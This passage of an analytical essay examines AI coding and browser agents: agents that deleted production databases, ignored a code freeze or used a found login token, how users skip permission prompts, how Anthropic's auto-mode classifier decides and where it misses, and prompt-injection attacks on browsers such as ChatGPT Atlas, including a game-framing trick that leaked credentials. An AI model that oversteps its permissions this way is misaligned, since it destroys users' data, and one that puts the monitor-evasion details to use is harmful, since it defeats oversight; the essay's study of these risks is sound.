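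Lemkin has reasons to speak well of Replit. The company features him in a customer story, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, and SaaStr lists Replit as a top-tier sponsor of its May 2026 conference. Still, the apps exist, and he gave agents far more work after the deletion than before it.

Railway made the documented repairs in the PocketOS case. It extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, protected backups in the same way, and promised to make the choice of tokens clearer. It also began working with Crane on its tools, according to Tom's Hardware. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article contains no response from either. Cursor already advertised protections against destructive commands. Crane wrote that a Cursor team member had admitted in December 2025 to a serious bug in one of these protections, after an agent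 ignored a user's order not to run anything.

Crane told ABC News four days after the deletion that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. "I think you'd be stupid not to," he said. But he worried that people had designed existing tools assuming a human would check each step.

These two reactions support the reply, since few things show an agent's unreliability more clearly than losing your own database to it. But both men had recovered their data when they made these comments, and the companies had already announced repairs. A permanent loss might have changed their minds. People who lost files and gave up on agents are also less likely to write about it or appear in a vendor's customer story.

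Lemkin's later use of agents fits the acceleration argument better than his first reaction does. He wrote in late 2025 that his first app had been too complex and the agent "too immature", and that the third version of Replit's agent was the first to work as part of his team. If his account is right, the flawed agent was good enough to keep him as a customer, but he gave agents much more work once they had improved.

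### Revenue before and after

Replit's revenue grew fastest before the deletion, so that growth is not evidence that customers ignored the incident. Its annualized revenue rose from $10 million at the end of 2024 to more than $100 million in June 2025, according to SaaStr's *The $10M-$100M ARR Sprint*. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives similar estimates of $16 million and $106 million.

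The one rough figure for the period after the deletion comes from Replit's revenue chief, Ghazi Masood, who described revenue growing from $2 million to $150 million in a year, according to Gainsight's *Why Replit’s CRO is Hiring 200 GTM People in 12 Months*. The podcast notes do not date those numbers. But revenue had already passed $2 million by the end of 2024, so if the numbers are right and comparable with the others, Replit must have reached $150 million before the end of 2025. That would be an increase of about 40 percent in at most six months, after a sixfold or tenfold increase in the six months before. The figures rule out a collapse in sales, and the slowdown need not be related to the deletion, because fast-growing companies usually slow down in percentage terms as they get larger.

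There is less evidence for Cursor. Sacra estimated its annual recurring revenue at $500 million in May 2025, but that was almost a year before the PocketOS deletion. The best available comparison is Claude Code, a rival product that also runs on Anthropic's models. Its revenue kept rising in the two months after the deletion. The news that a Claude model had deleted a company's database may have slowed that growth or had no effect on it.

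Better models are one explanation for why sales kept rising. Lemkin wrote in May 2026 that most of the technology industry had not taken coding agents seriously before December 2025, and that the large gains in productivity came with new Claude models in the months after. Sales figures alone can't show why customers came. The growth supports the reply if they came for the models' new capabilities, and the acceleration argument if they came because the models made fewer mistakes.

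Lower prices could also have brought in customers, and Stack Overflow's respondents saw cost as less of an obstacle in 2026 than a year before. But Sacra estimates that Replit's average revenue per user rose from about $192 to $575 in the year before the deletion, while the number of paying customers rose from 15,000 to 175,000. The price per task may still have fallen while customers gave agents many more tasks. Lemkin, at least, said in Replit's customer story that he hardly looks at his bill.

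A third possibility is that the repairs attracted customers or kept them from leaving. Separate databases let people build apps with real customer data at much less risk, which could matter much more to a business than to a hobbyist. Replit could look for this effect in its records by comparing how many customers launched such apps before and after the change. Outsiders can see only total revenue, which would have risen under any of these explanations.

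### The missing denominator

It is equally hard to tell from the incidents how dangerous coding agents are. The number of failures that become public depends on three things:

public reports = sessions × chance of failure per session × share of failures reported.

Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor. They did not count sessions or unreported failures, so the higher count doesn't mean Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have had more users, or users more inclined to post complaints on GitHub.

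An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 public reports of serious deletions in a year and one victim in 50 makes a public report, so 5,000 deletions took place. If people ran a billion sessions that year, the risk was 1 in 200,000 per session. If they ran 10 million, it was 1 in 2,000. A programmer who starts 20 sessions on each of 250 working days runs 5,000 a year, so the chance of at least one serious deletion in a year is about 2.5 percent at the lower risk and about 92 percent at the higher. The same 100 reports could come from a tool that most programmers would accept or from one that almost nobody would knowingly use.

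A billion sessions is a reasonable guess for 2026. If each of the 20 million people who used OpenAI's agents weekly by August ran only one session a week, they would run about a billion a year. Growth in use also distorts trends in reported failures. If sessions rise tenfold while reports triple, and people report the same share of failures, the risk per session has fallen by 70 percent.

Incident databases do not fill this gap. The AI Incident Database treats the Replit deletion as one incident with five reports, and the security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data protection products, so it benefits if customers worry about such damage, but even a neutral count would not fill the gap. The databases also repeat errors from early news reports. The AI-generated summary in the OECD entry on PocketOS mentions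 "significant data loss" but not that Railway restored the data.

Press coverage depends on the story as well as the damage. A Railway customer wrote on the company's forum that Railway's own agent, which the customer had asked to look into a connection error, had deleted a database and a disk with about 400 megabytes of backups. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, posted by johanstivenrengifo, shows no replies. Crane's post about a similar accident, which had more than 6.8 million views within days, described a deletion that took nine seconds, an apology in the agent's own words and stranded customers. Because accidents like the one on the forum get little attention, there are more of them than the news suggests, but the risk in any one session is smaller than the news suggests because nothing goes wrong in millions of sessions.

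This also affects whether the growth in use supports the reply. People may have kept using coding agents because they were willing to put up with serious failures. Or they may have read about the failures, worked with an agent for months without experiencing one, and concluded that it was reliable enough for their tasks. In the second case, the reply is wrong to assume that they adopted an agent despite its unreliability, and their behavior is weak evidence of how many would have stayed with an agent that failed them every week.

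## Permission prompts and how users bypass them

Of the 290 reports about misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved automatically approved actions. Accident reports can't show how many people use such settings without harm, but Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code can. Anthropic has also tested how often people stop a dangerous command when a prompt appears. It published much of this while promoting a replacement for the prompts, so it had an interest in showing how badly they work.

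### How coding agents ask for permission

Claude Code has six permission modes, which differ in what the agent can do without asking. This table condenses Anthropic's documentation:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run commands that only read |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the folder it is working in |
| Plan | Read and explore, but not edit until the user approves a plan |
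| Don't ask | Only what Manual mode or the user's rules allow; it refuses the rest |
| Auto | Most things, after a second model has checked the riskier ones |
| Bypass | Almost everything, with no check |

Manual mode was the default until August 2026. When the agent requests a shell command, a line of text that starts a program, the user can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and turn off the prompt for similar commands. Users can also write allow rules in advance, which let every command matching a pattern run without a prompt.

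Approving a command can authorize far more than the command shows. For example, "python cleanup.py" runs the program in the file cleanup.py, but it doesn't reveal what the file contains, and the agent may have written the file a minute earlier. The program can do nearly anything the user's own account can do, such as erase folders or send saved passwords to another computer. An allow rule for all commands that begin with "python" therefore permits almost anything. Even a narrow rule that lets the agent run a project's tests permits any code in the test files, which the agent can edit. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a team can store its permission settings with its code and share them with every developer, so one person's rule can also apply to colleagues.

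A sandbox limits what a command can reach, whether or not anyone has read the command. The operating system enforces the limit, so a program inside the sandbox can't write to folders outside it. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxed commands can still delete the folder the agent is working in. By default the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule or bypass mode approves that retry without a prompt.

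Bypass mode needs no upkeep but offers almost no protection. Users turn it on with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which Anthropic tells them in its documentation to use only in an isolated environment without internet access. Claude Code shows a warning the first time and doesn't repeat it once the user accepts. It still requires confirmation for a few extreme deletions, such as erasing the user's home folder. A later version added a setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name, that removes this prompt as well.

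In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 commercial and open-source agents in April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while they work. They point out that each click on "always allow" expands the agent's permissions, and that no product has a systematic way to reduce them again. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could not inspect or control much.

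### How often people approve

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March, the company reported 93 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9 percent of them. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users became less careful or that newer models triggered fewer prompts worth refusing. Anthropic contrasts the figure with plans, which are proposals for how to do a job. Users reject 39 percent of plans, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But people often reject a plan to ask for changes, which they have no reason to do with a harmless command.

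Settings are better evidence because they show what users no longer review at all. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for programs such as Python, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command. If these are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that covers almost anything. If they are percentages of only the users who wrote a rule, about a quarter of all users have one that broad.

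About 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Turning off the prompt for one harmless command gives up little oversight, but 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which is the best evidence of lost oversight. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, as the documentation recommends, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

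People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

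Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful monitoring. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more in one turn, so there is more to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust agents from the start, since those who disliked the tool would have left.

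### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

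The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, and auto mode blocked it 89 percent of the time. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of cases in which the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
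| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If a company had people this inattentive check every command auto mode let through, they would have to answer a prompt for each one, and the share of commands blocked would rise from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Some of this drop may reflect a change in who was still answering, because testers who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than those who read each one.

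The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had none of their own files at risk and may have been less careful than developers at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. It isn't clear which effect was stronger, so 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch in their own projects. Still, developers could catch commands like these at several times the testers' rate and fall short of auto mode's 89 percent.

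The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent despite being useless. The best figure for false alarms comes from March, when auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. In the same tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Those cases are closer to the accidents at Replit and PocketOS than planted commands are, but 52 is a small sample.

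People supervise agents better when prompts are few and in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 60 percent of these. They judged each action on its merits, approving a phone call to the airport 88 percent of the time but a public post about the user's trip only 21 percent of the time.

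Yan's participants were no more careful when they saw fewer prompts. In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that overreached. Participants blocked those seven 54 percent of the time. A third group could write standing rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that came up. An automatic reviewer that refers doubtful cases to a person may therefore lose much of its benefit when that person decides.

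Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model judged that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manual approval sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

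### Why people stop checking

People may bypass permission prompts because they want autonomy whatever the risk, or because they have learned from experience that most actions are safe. People with the first motive will give a safer agent no more freedom than an unsafe one, which is the assumption behind the reply, but people with the second will give more freedom to an agent that behaves better.

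For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve them by default. The 48 percent figure is probably too high, given how few of Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

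Most respondents distinguished between risks. 77 percent were more careful when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 62 percent would never give it sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it full administrator rights. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes a similar approach by Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto. He lets an agent work with few interruptions on most tasks but checks each action by hand when it touches production infrastructure.

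The idea that people relax because nothing has gone wrong has more support. About a third of Salerno's respondents had become less careful about requests over time, and a similar share watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. They are probably right that the typical action is safe. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8 percent of the actions that customers' agents took through its API appeared to be irreversible, although another model made that judgment and couldn't always distinguish simulated actions from real ones.

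Experience is weak evidence about rare disasters. If someone has approved *n* commands and none did harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A developer who approves 100 commands a day will have approved 10,000 after 100 working days. Even if all of them were harmless, the true rate could still be as high as about one harmful command in 3,300, or one every 33 working days. People can therefore learn that prompts are usually a waste of time long before they know whether it is safe to ignore them.

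Salerno and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that people approve requests because they are fatigued or have a deadline. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Such users haven't decided that the risk is acceptable or that the agent is safe. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this explanation well, since anyone who read the planted command had reason to refuse it, however harmless the earlier ones had been. If fatigue is the main cause, the number of interruptions may affect how much freedom people give an agent as much as the agent's reliability does.

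One interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Publicized failures can therefore change how closely people supervise an agent even if those people keep using it, and adoption figures don't measure this effect.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a check by a second language model, called the classifier. Claude Code handles each action in this order:

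1. It applies the user's own rules. A rule against an action blocks it, and a narrow allow rule lets it through. Broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, don't count in auto mode.
2. It allows actions that only read, and most edits in the folder the agent is working in.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which allows the action or blocks it.

In the version that Anthropic described in March, the classifier worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and stopped 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The second reasoned about only the blocked actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. Anthropic accepted a rise in the share of real overreaching actions missed, from 6.6 to 17 percent, in return for fewer interruptions.

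The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor an attacker's text on a web page can persuade it to approve an action. A separate check scans those files and pages for hidden instructions. The classifier checks whether the user has authorized the particular action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them from a shared server. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

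The classifier would treat a freeze like the one Lemkin declared on Replit as a reason to block an action. But it rereads the conversation for each check, so it can miss an instruction that Claude Code dropped when shortening the record of a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action, since Claude Code enforces such rules without using a model.

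When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is notified and usually tries another approach. In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, the programmer timwei (2026) describes how Claude tried to look through saved login details after an upload to GitHub failed. Auto mode blocked this, and Claude gave timwei two commands to run by hand instead. At PocketOS, an agent in a different product had searched for a login token and used it.

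After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In the original design, the run ended if nobody was there to answer. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action but lets the agent continue.

### From a safer bypass to the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to bypass mode but still recommended using it in isolated environments. Its engineers wrote that month that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, and that it was meant for people who would otherwise skip the permission prompts.

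Over the following months, Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user. It also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the share of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. By then Anthropic's staff had largely switched to auto mode. Willison, an independent developer, quotes two Anthropic employees who said at a conference that "almost every single person uses auto mode" at the company.

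On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had chosen another mode. According to timwei, a software update on September 25 extended this default to every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the change three days later. Organizations with special settings for American health privacy law kept Manual mode. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, but it still recommended that people review changes to important production systems themselves.

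This history supports the reply in one respect, because users did not wait for a safer way to let the agent run without approval. In the February study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, even new users did so in about a fifth of their sessions. According to the August article, a quarter of sessions still started in bypass mode, although some of those users may not have had access to the preview.

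How companies used the new mode supports the acceleration argument. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, disliked the prompts, but the company considered bypass mode too dangerous to allow. Auto mode's safeguard removed that objection, and agents there work through the night. The engineer Kai Zhou told Vorwerck that one had run from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, and that "only auto mode enables this kind of workload". But Zhou had already begun to build a similar reviewer and stopped when Anthropic released its own, so Nuro might soon have had one anyway. Nuro is also an example that Anthropic chose to feature.

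Anthropic promoted the change as both safer and better for long unattended work. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Much of that increase comes from removing the prompts, which were interruptions, so it doesn't mean that agents complete nine times as much work.

Anthropic also reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25 percent more pull requests. This compares users with non-users, who may have differed from the start. For example, suppose heavy users of Claude Code submit 11 pull requests a month and light users submit 7, with or without auto mode. If three quarters of auto mode users are heavy users and only one quarter of the others are, auto mode users will average 10 pull requests and the others 8, a 25 percent difference that auto mode did not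 cause.

Anthropic could get a better estimate from its own rollout. In mid-August, auto mode became the default for Team customers, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. If pull requests then rose more among Team customers than among comparable Enterprise customers, the new default would be a likely cause, because long-standing differences between the groups would not explain a change at that moment.

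## Browser agents released with a known security flaw

A browser agent opens web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for its user. It can do damage by mistake, as coding agents did in the best-known deletions, but it can also do damage because a stranger put instructions in a page or email it reads. OpenAI described this flaw publicly on the day it released its own browser, so this case shows more clearly than the deletions do that a company knowingly deployed a flawed agent.

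### Why a web page can redirect an agent

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. It works because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page as one text input, and uses wording and context to determine which parts to follow. Developers can make attacks fail more often by labeling a page's text as untrusted and training the model to ignore commands in it, but the model still has to interpret the text to decide what to do with it. Older software can separate commands from data more strictly. For example, a program that looks up a customer in a database can send the customer's name apart from the command, so the database won't run the name as a command, whatever it contains.

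A browser agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads. To book a table, it must follow the restaurant's directions for filling in the form. If the user asks it to deal with the morning's emails, some will contain requests that the user would want it to carry out. The agent therefore has to judge whose instructions to follow and for what purposes, and an attacker only has to write something that makes it judge wrongly. George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*).

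How much an attacker gains depends on the accounts the agent can use. When someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie, data that identifies the user on later visits. An agent in that browser sends the same cookie, so a bank or an email provider treats its clicks as the user's own. Srini Devadas, a professor at MIT, told Nolan that an assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful, and that tricking the assistant is then like tricking the user. An agent without any logins is much safer, but it can't read email or pay a bill.

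Browser agents also weaken the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995 to stop one website from reading or changing what another one shows. The policy lets someone open an unsafe page in one tab and a bank account in the next. An agent that can read both pages and type into either can carry information between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) explain in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy then protects users only as well as the agent resists prompt injection.

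### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser built around its chatbot, on October 21, 2025. Mac users worldwide could download it, and Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could try a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks in the browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that hidden instructions in a page or email could lead the agent to steal data from sites the user was logged in to, and that "our safeguards will not stop every attack".

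Under those safeguards, the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It was supposed to pause on certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, unless the user was watching. Users could also run it in logged-out mode, without access to their accounts.

By the next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had written that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". He recommended letting the agent use logged-in accounts only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed the admission and called logged-out mode "very smart", but objected that the advice left security decisions to users, most of whom can't make them well. Willison also tried to trigger the pause on sensitive sites by opening GitHub and an online bank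 and then switching to another program, but the agent kept going both times.

Willison's main objection was that stopping 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the attacks that still work. If each version of an attack has a 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 independent versions has a 63 percent chance that at least one works. The attacker can then use that version on many people until OpenAI notices and blocks it. Willison thought OpenAI had an advantage at this stage, since it can watch for new attacks across all its users.

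OpenAI kept working on the problem after the launch. In December it described a model it had trained to find attacks by trying them on a simulated agent and learning from the results. The model found kinds of attack that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

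OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido said in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that automated searches catch obvious failures but leave the basic problem in place until agents have clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow.

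The December article advised users against broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their emails and do whatever was needed. But in February 2026, OpenAI made the agent more persistent at tedious work, such as going through hundreds of emails to list what the user needed to do, according to the release notes in its *ChatGPT Atlas*. Listing tasks is safer than acting on them, but the agent still has to read hundreds of messages that anyone could have sent.

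### Downloads and advice to wait

Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software, published the figure that best supports the view that companies took up Atlas despite the flaw. Its *Browser Agent Security Risk* (2025) reports that in the week of the launch, at least one employee had downloaded Atlas at 27.7 percent of organizations. But only 1.7 percent of company Macs had it. The two figures differ so much because one employee's download is enough to count a whole organization. If every Mac independently had a 1.7 percent chance of a download, a company with 100 Macs would have an 82 percent chance of at least one.

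Daily downloads of Atlas also fell quickly, from about 7 per 1,000 Macs on the first day to 1.3 on the seventh. These figures don't measure how many people kept using the browser or used agent mode, which wasn't available on the free plan. But the warnings didn't stop people from trying such products. Perplexity, an AI search company, had released a browser agent called Comet in July 2025, and the rival browser maker Brave had published a way to attack it before Atlas came out. In the week of Atlas's release, companies' employees still downloaded Comet about six times as often as in the week Comet launched.

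In December 2025, the technology research firm Gartner told large companies' security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as Thurrott's *Gartner* reports. Gartner's definition covers any browser that has an AI sidebar and can carry out tasks on websites by itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner's reasons included prompt injection, the loss of company data to outside AI services, and mistakes such as booking the wrong flights. Gartner also worried that employees would have an agent complete their security training. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells such training, thought that blanket bans rarely last and that companies should assess each product instead.

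Cyberhaven's count predates Gartner's advice by more than a month, so it isn't evidence that companies ignored the advice. The advice is some evidence for the acceleration argument, because Gartner told companies to wait until they could manage the risks, and a more trustworthy agent would give them less reason to wait.

OpenAI's terms also differed by type of customer. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, Atlas was on by default for Business customers, but Enterprise customers, typically larger organizations, had to turn it on. OpenAI told both groups not to use it with regulated, confidential or production data. Atlas produced no logs for companies' compliance systems, and OpenAI's security certifications did not cover it. Some of these are ordinary gaps in a new product, unrelated to prompt injection, but they kept Atlas away from the most valuable company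 data for months after consumers could connect it to their bank accounts. Trustworthiness may therefore affect deployment much more in organizations with security departments than among individuals.

### What outside testers found

In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX published an attack that worked on all six products it tested. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension and browsers from three smaller companies. LayerX used a malicious page to persuade each agent that it was playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. The agent then copied login details from another site and handed them over. LayerX used a harmless file in place of real secrets.

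In July, the University of Washington publicized another set of tests, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had run on seven browsers in late January and early February. They carried out a complete theft of data between websites on one, Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Google's Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for such a theft, which would work if an attacker got a prompt injection past the model. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access to pages. Firefox was the least risky and could also do the least. Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the research.

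The companies responded very differently to the two reports, as LayerX and the University of Washington describe:

| Company | Response to LayerX | Response to the University of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed the problem | Declined the report |
| Anthropic | Issued a fix that failed | Did not respond |
| Perplexity | Closed the report without acting | Declined the report |
| Google, Microsoft, Brave | Not tested | Discussed the findings with the researchers |
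| Firefox | Not tested | Did not respond |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | Did not respond | Not tested |

According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. A company might reasonably prioritize attacks that already work. But if no model can resist every injection, the access the browser gives the agent determines how much an attacker can steal when one succeeds. Companies can reduce that access without solving prompt injection.

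*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) examined eight agents and found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every product, according to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices*. Some companies told the researchers that they didn't consider the issues a concern, while others gave the issues the second-highest priority. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (June 2026) introduced a set of tests for leaks between websites and found that browser agents were still vulnerable.

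LayerX reported a working attack on each product but gave no success rate, so its results show that attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed. The June headlines also described products that were at least five months old, because LayerX had reported the flaw to five of the companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026.

Reports of real victims are much rarer than demonstrations of attacks. In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome that moved between a user's logged-in accounts. Approval prompts did not reliably stop the attacks. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation. As with coding agents, many people may have kept using browser agents because nothing had gone wrong for them.

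Roesner gave another explanation for the agents' early release, telling the university that companies "are pushing out these browsers because they're under competitive pressure". This supports the modest version of the reply, that competition affects deployment more than reliability does. About nine months after Atlas first became available to the public, her colleague Kohlbrenner said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

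### How newer models resisted attacks

The best results come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions for an agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. It ran each scenario ten times against every model, using the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on July 17 and the same browser connection each time.

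| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

With 720 attempts per model, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates work out to 42 successful attacks with automatic review and 137 without it. Review stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so most of their advantage in this test came from the models themselves, and the test could hardly measure what auto mode added.

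Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 percent (3/720) at 95 percent confidence, if all the attempts were independent. But ten runs of one scenario are much alike, and counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4 percent (3/72). Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tuned them on one of the newer models might do better.

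The comparison between the two companies is also uncertain. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before the article appeared, which could change the result. Trajectory Labs ran the models through a test connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension, so the products people install may be safer. OpenAI's models did worse when they used a browser through screenshots than when tools gave them text.

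Between October 2025 and these tests, OpenAI trained its agent against newly discovered attacks, Anthropic released several new models, and both companies added a second model to review an agent's actions. Nobody ran these 72 scenarios on Atlas at its launch, so the results don't measure how much safer browser agents became. When Trajectory Labs tested these models, OpenAI had been selling a browser agent for nine months while calling the central security problem unsolved.

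This history fits the version of the reply in which companies would make agents reliable anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to make their agents more resistant to attacks, and they did much of that work after release. Outsiders also helped. LayerX told OpenAI about its attack nine days after Atlas came out, and OpenAI fixed the flaw, although similar warnings had little effect at other companies.

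### What the closure of Atlas shows

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working a month later. The company told users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that it was moving the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex.

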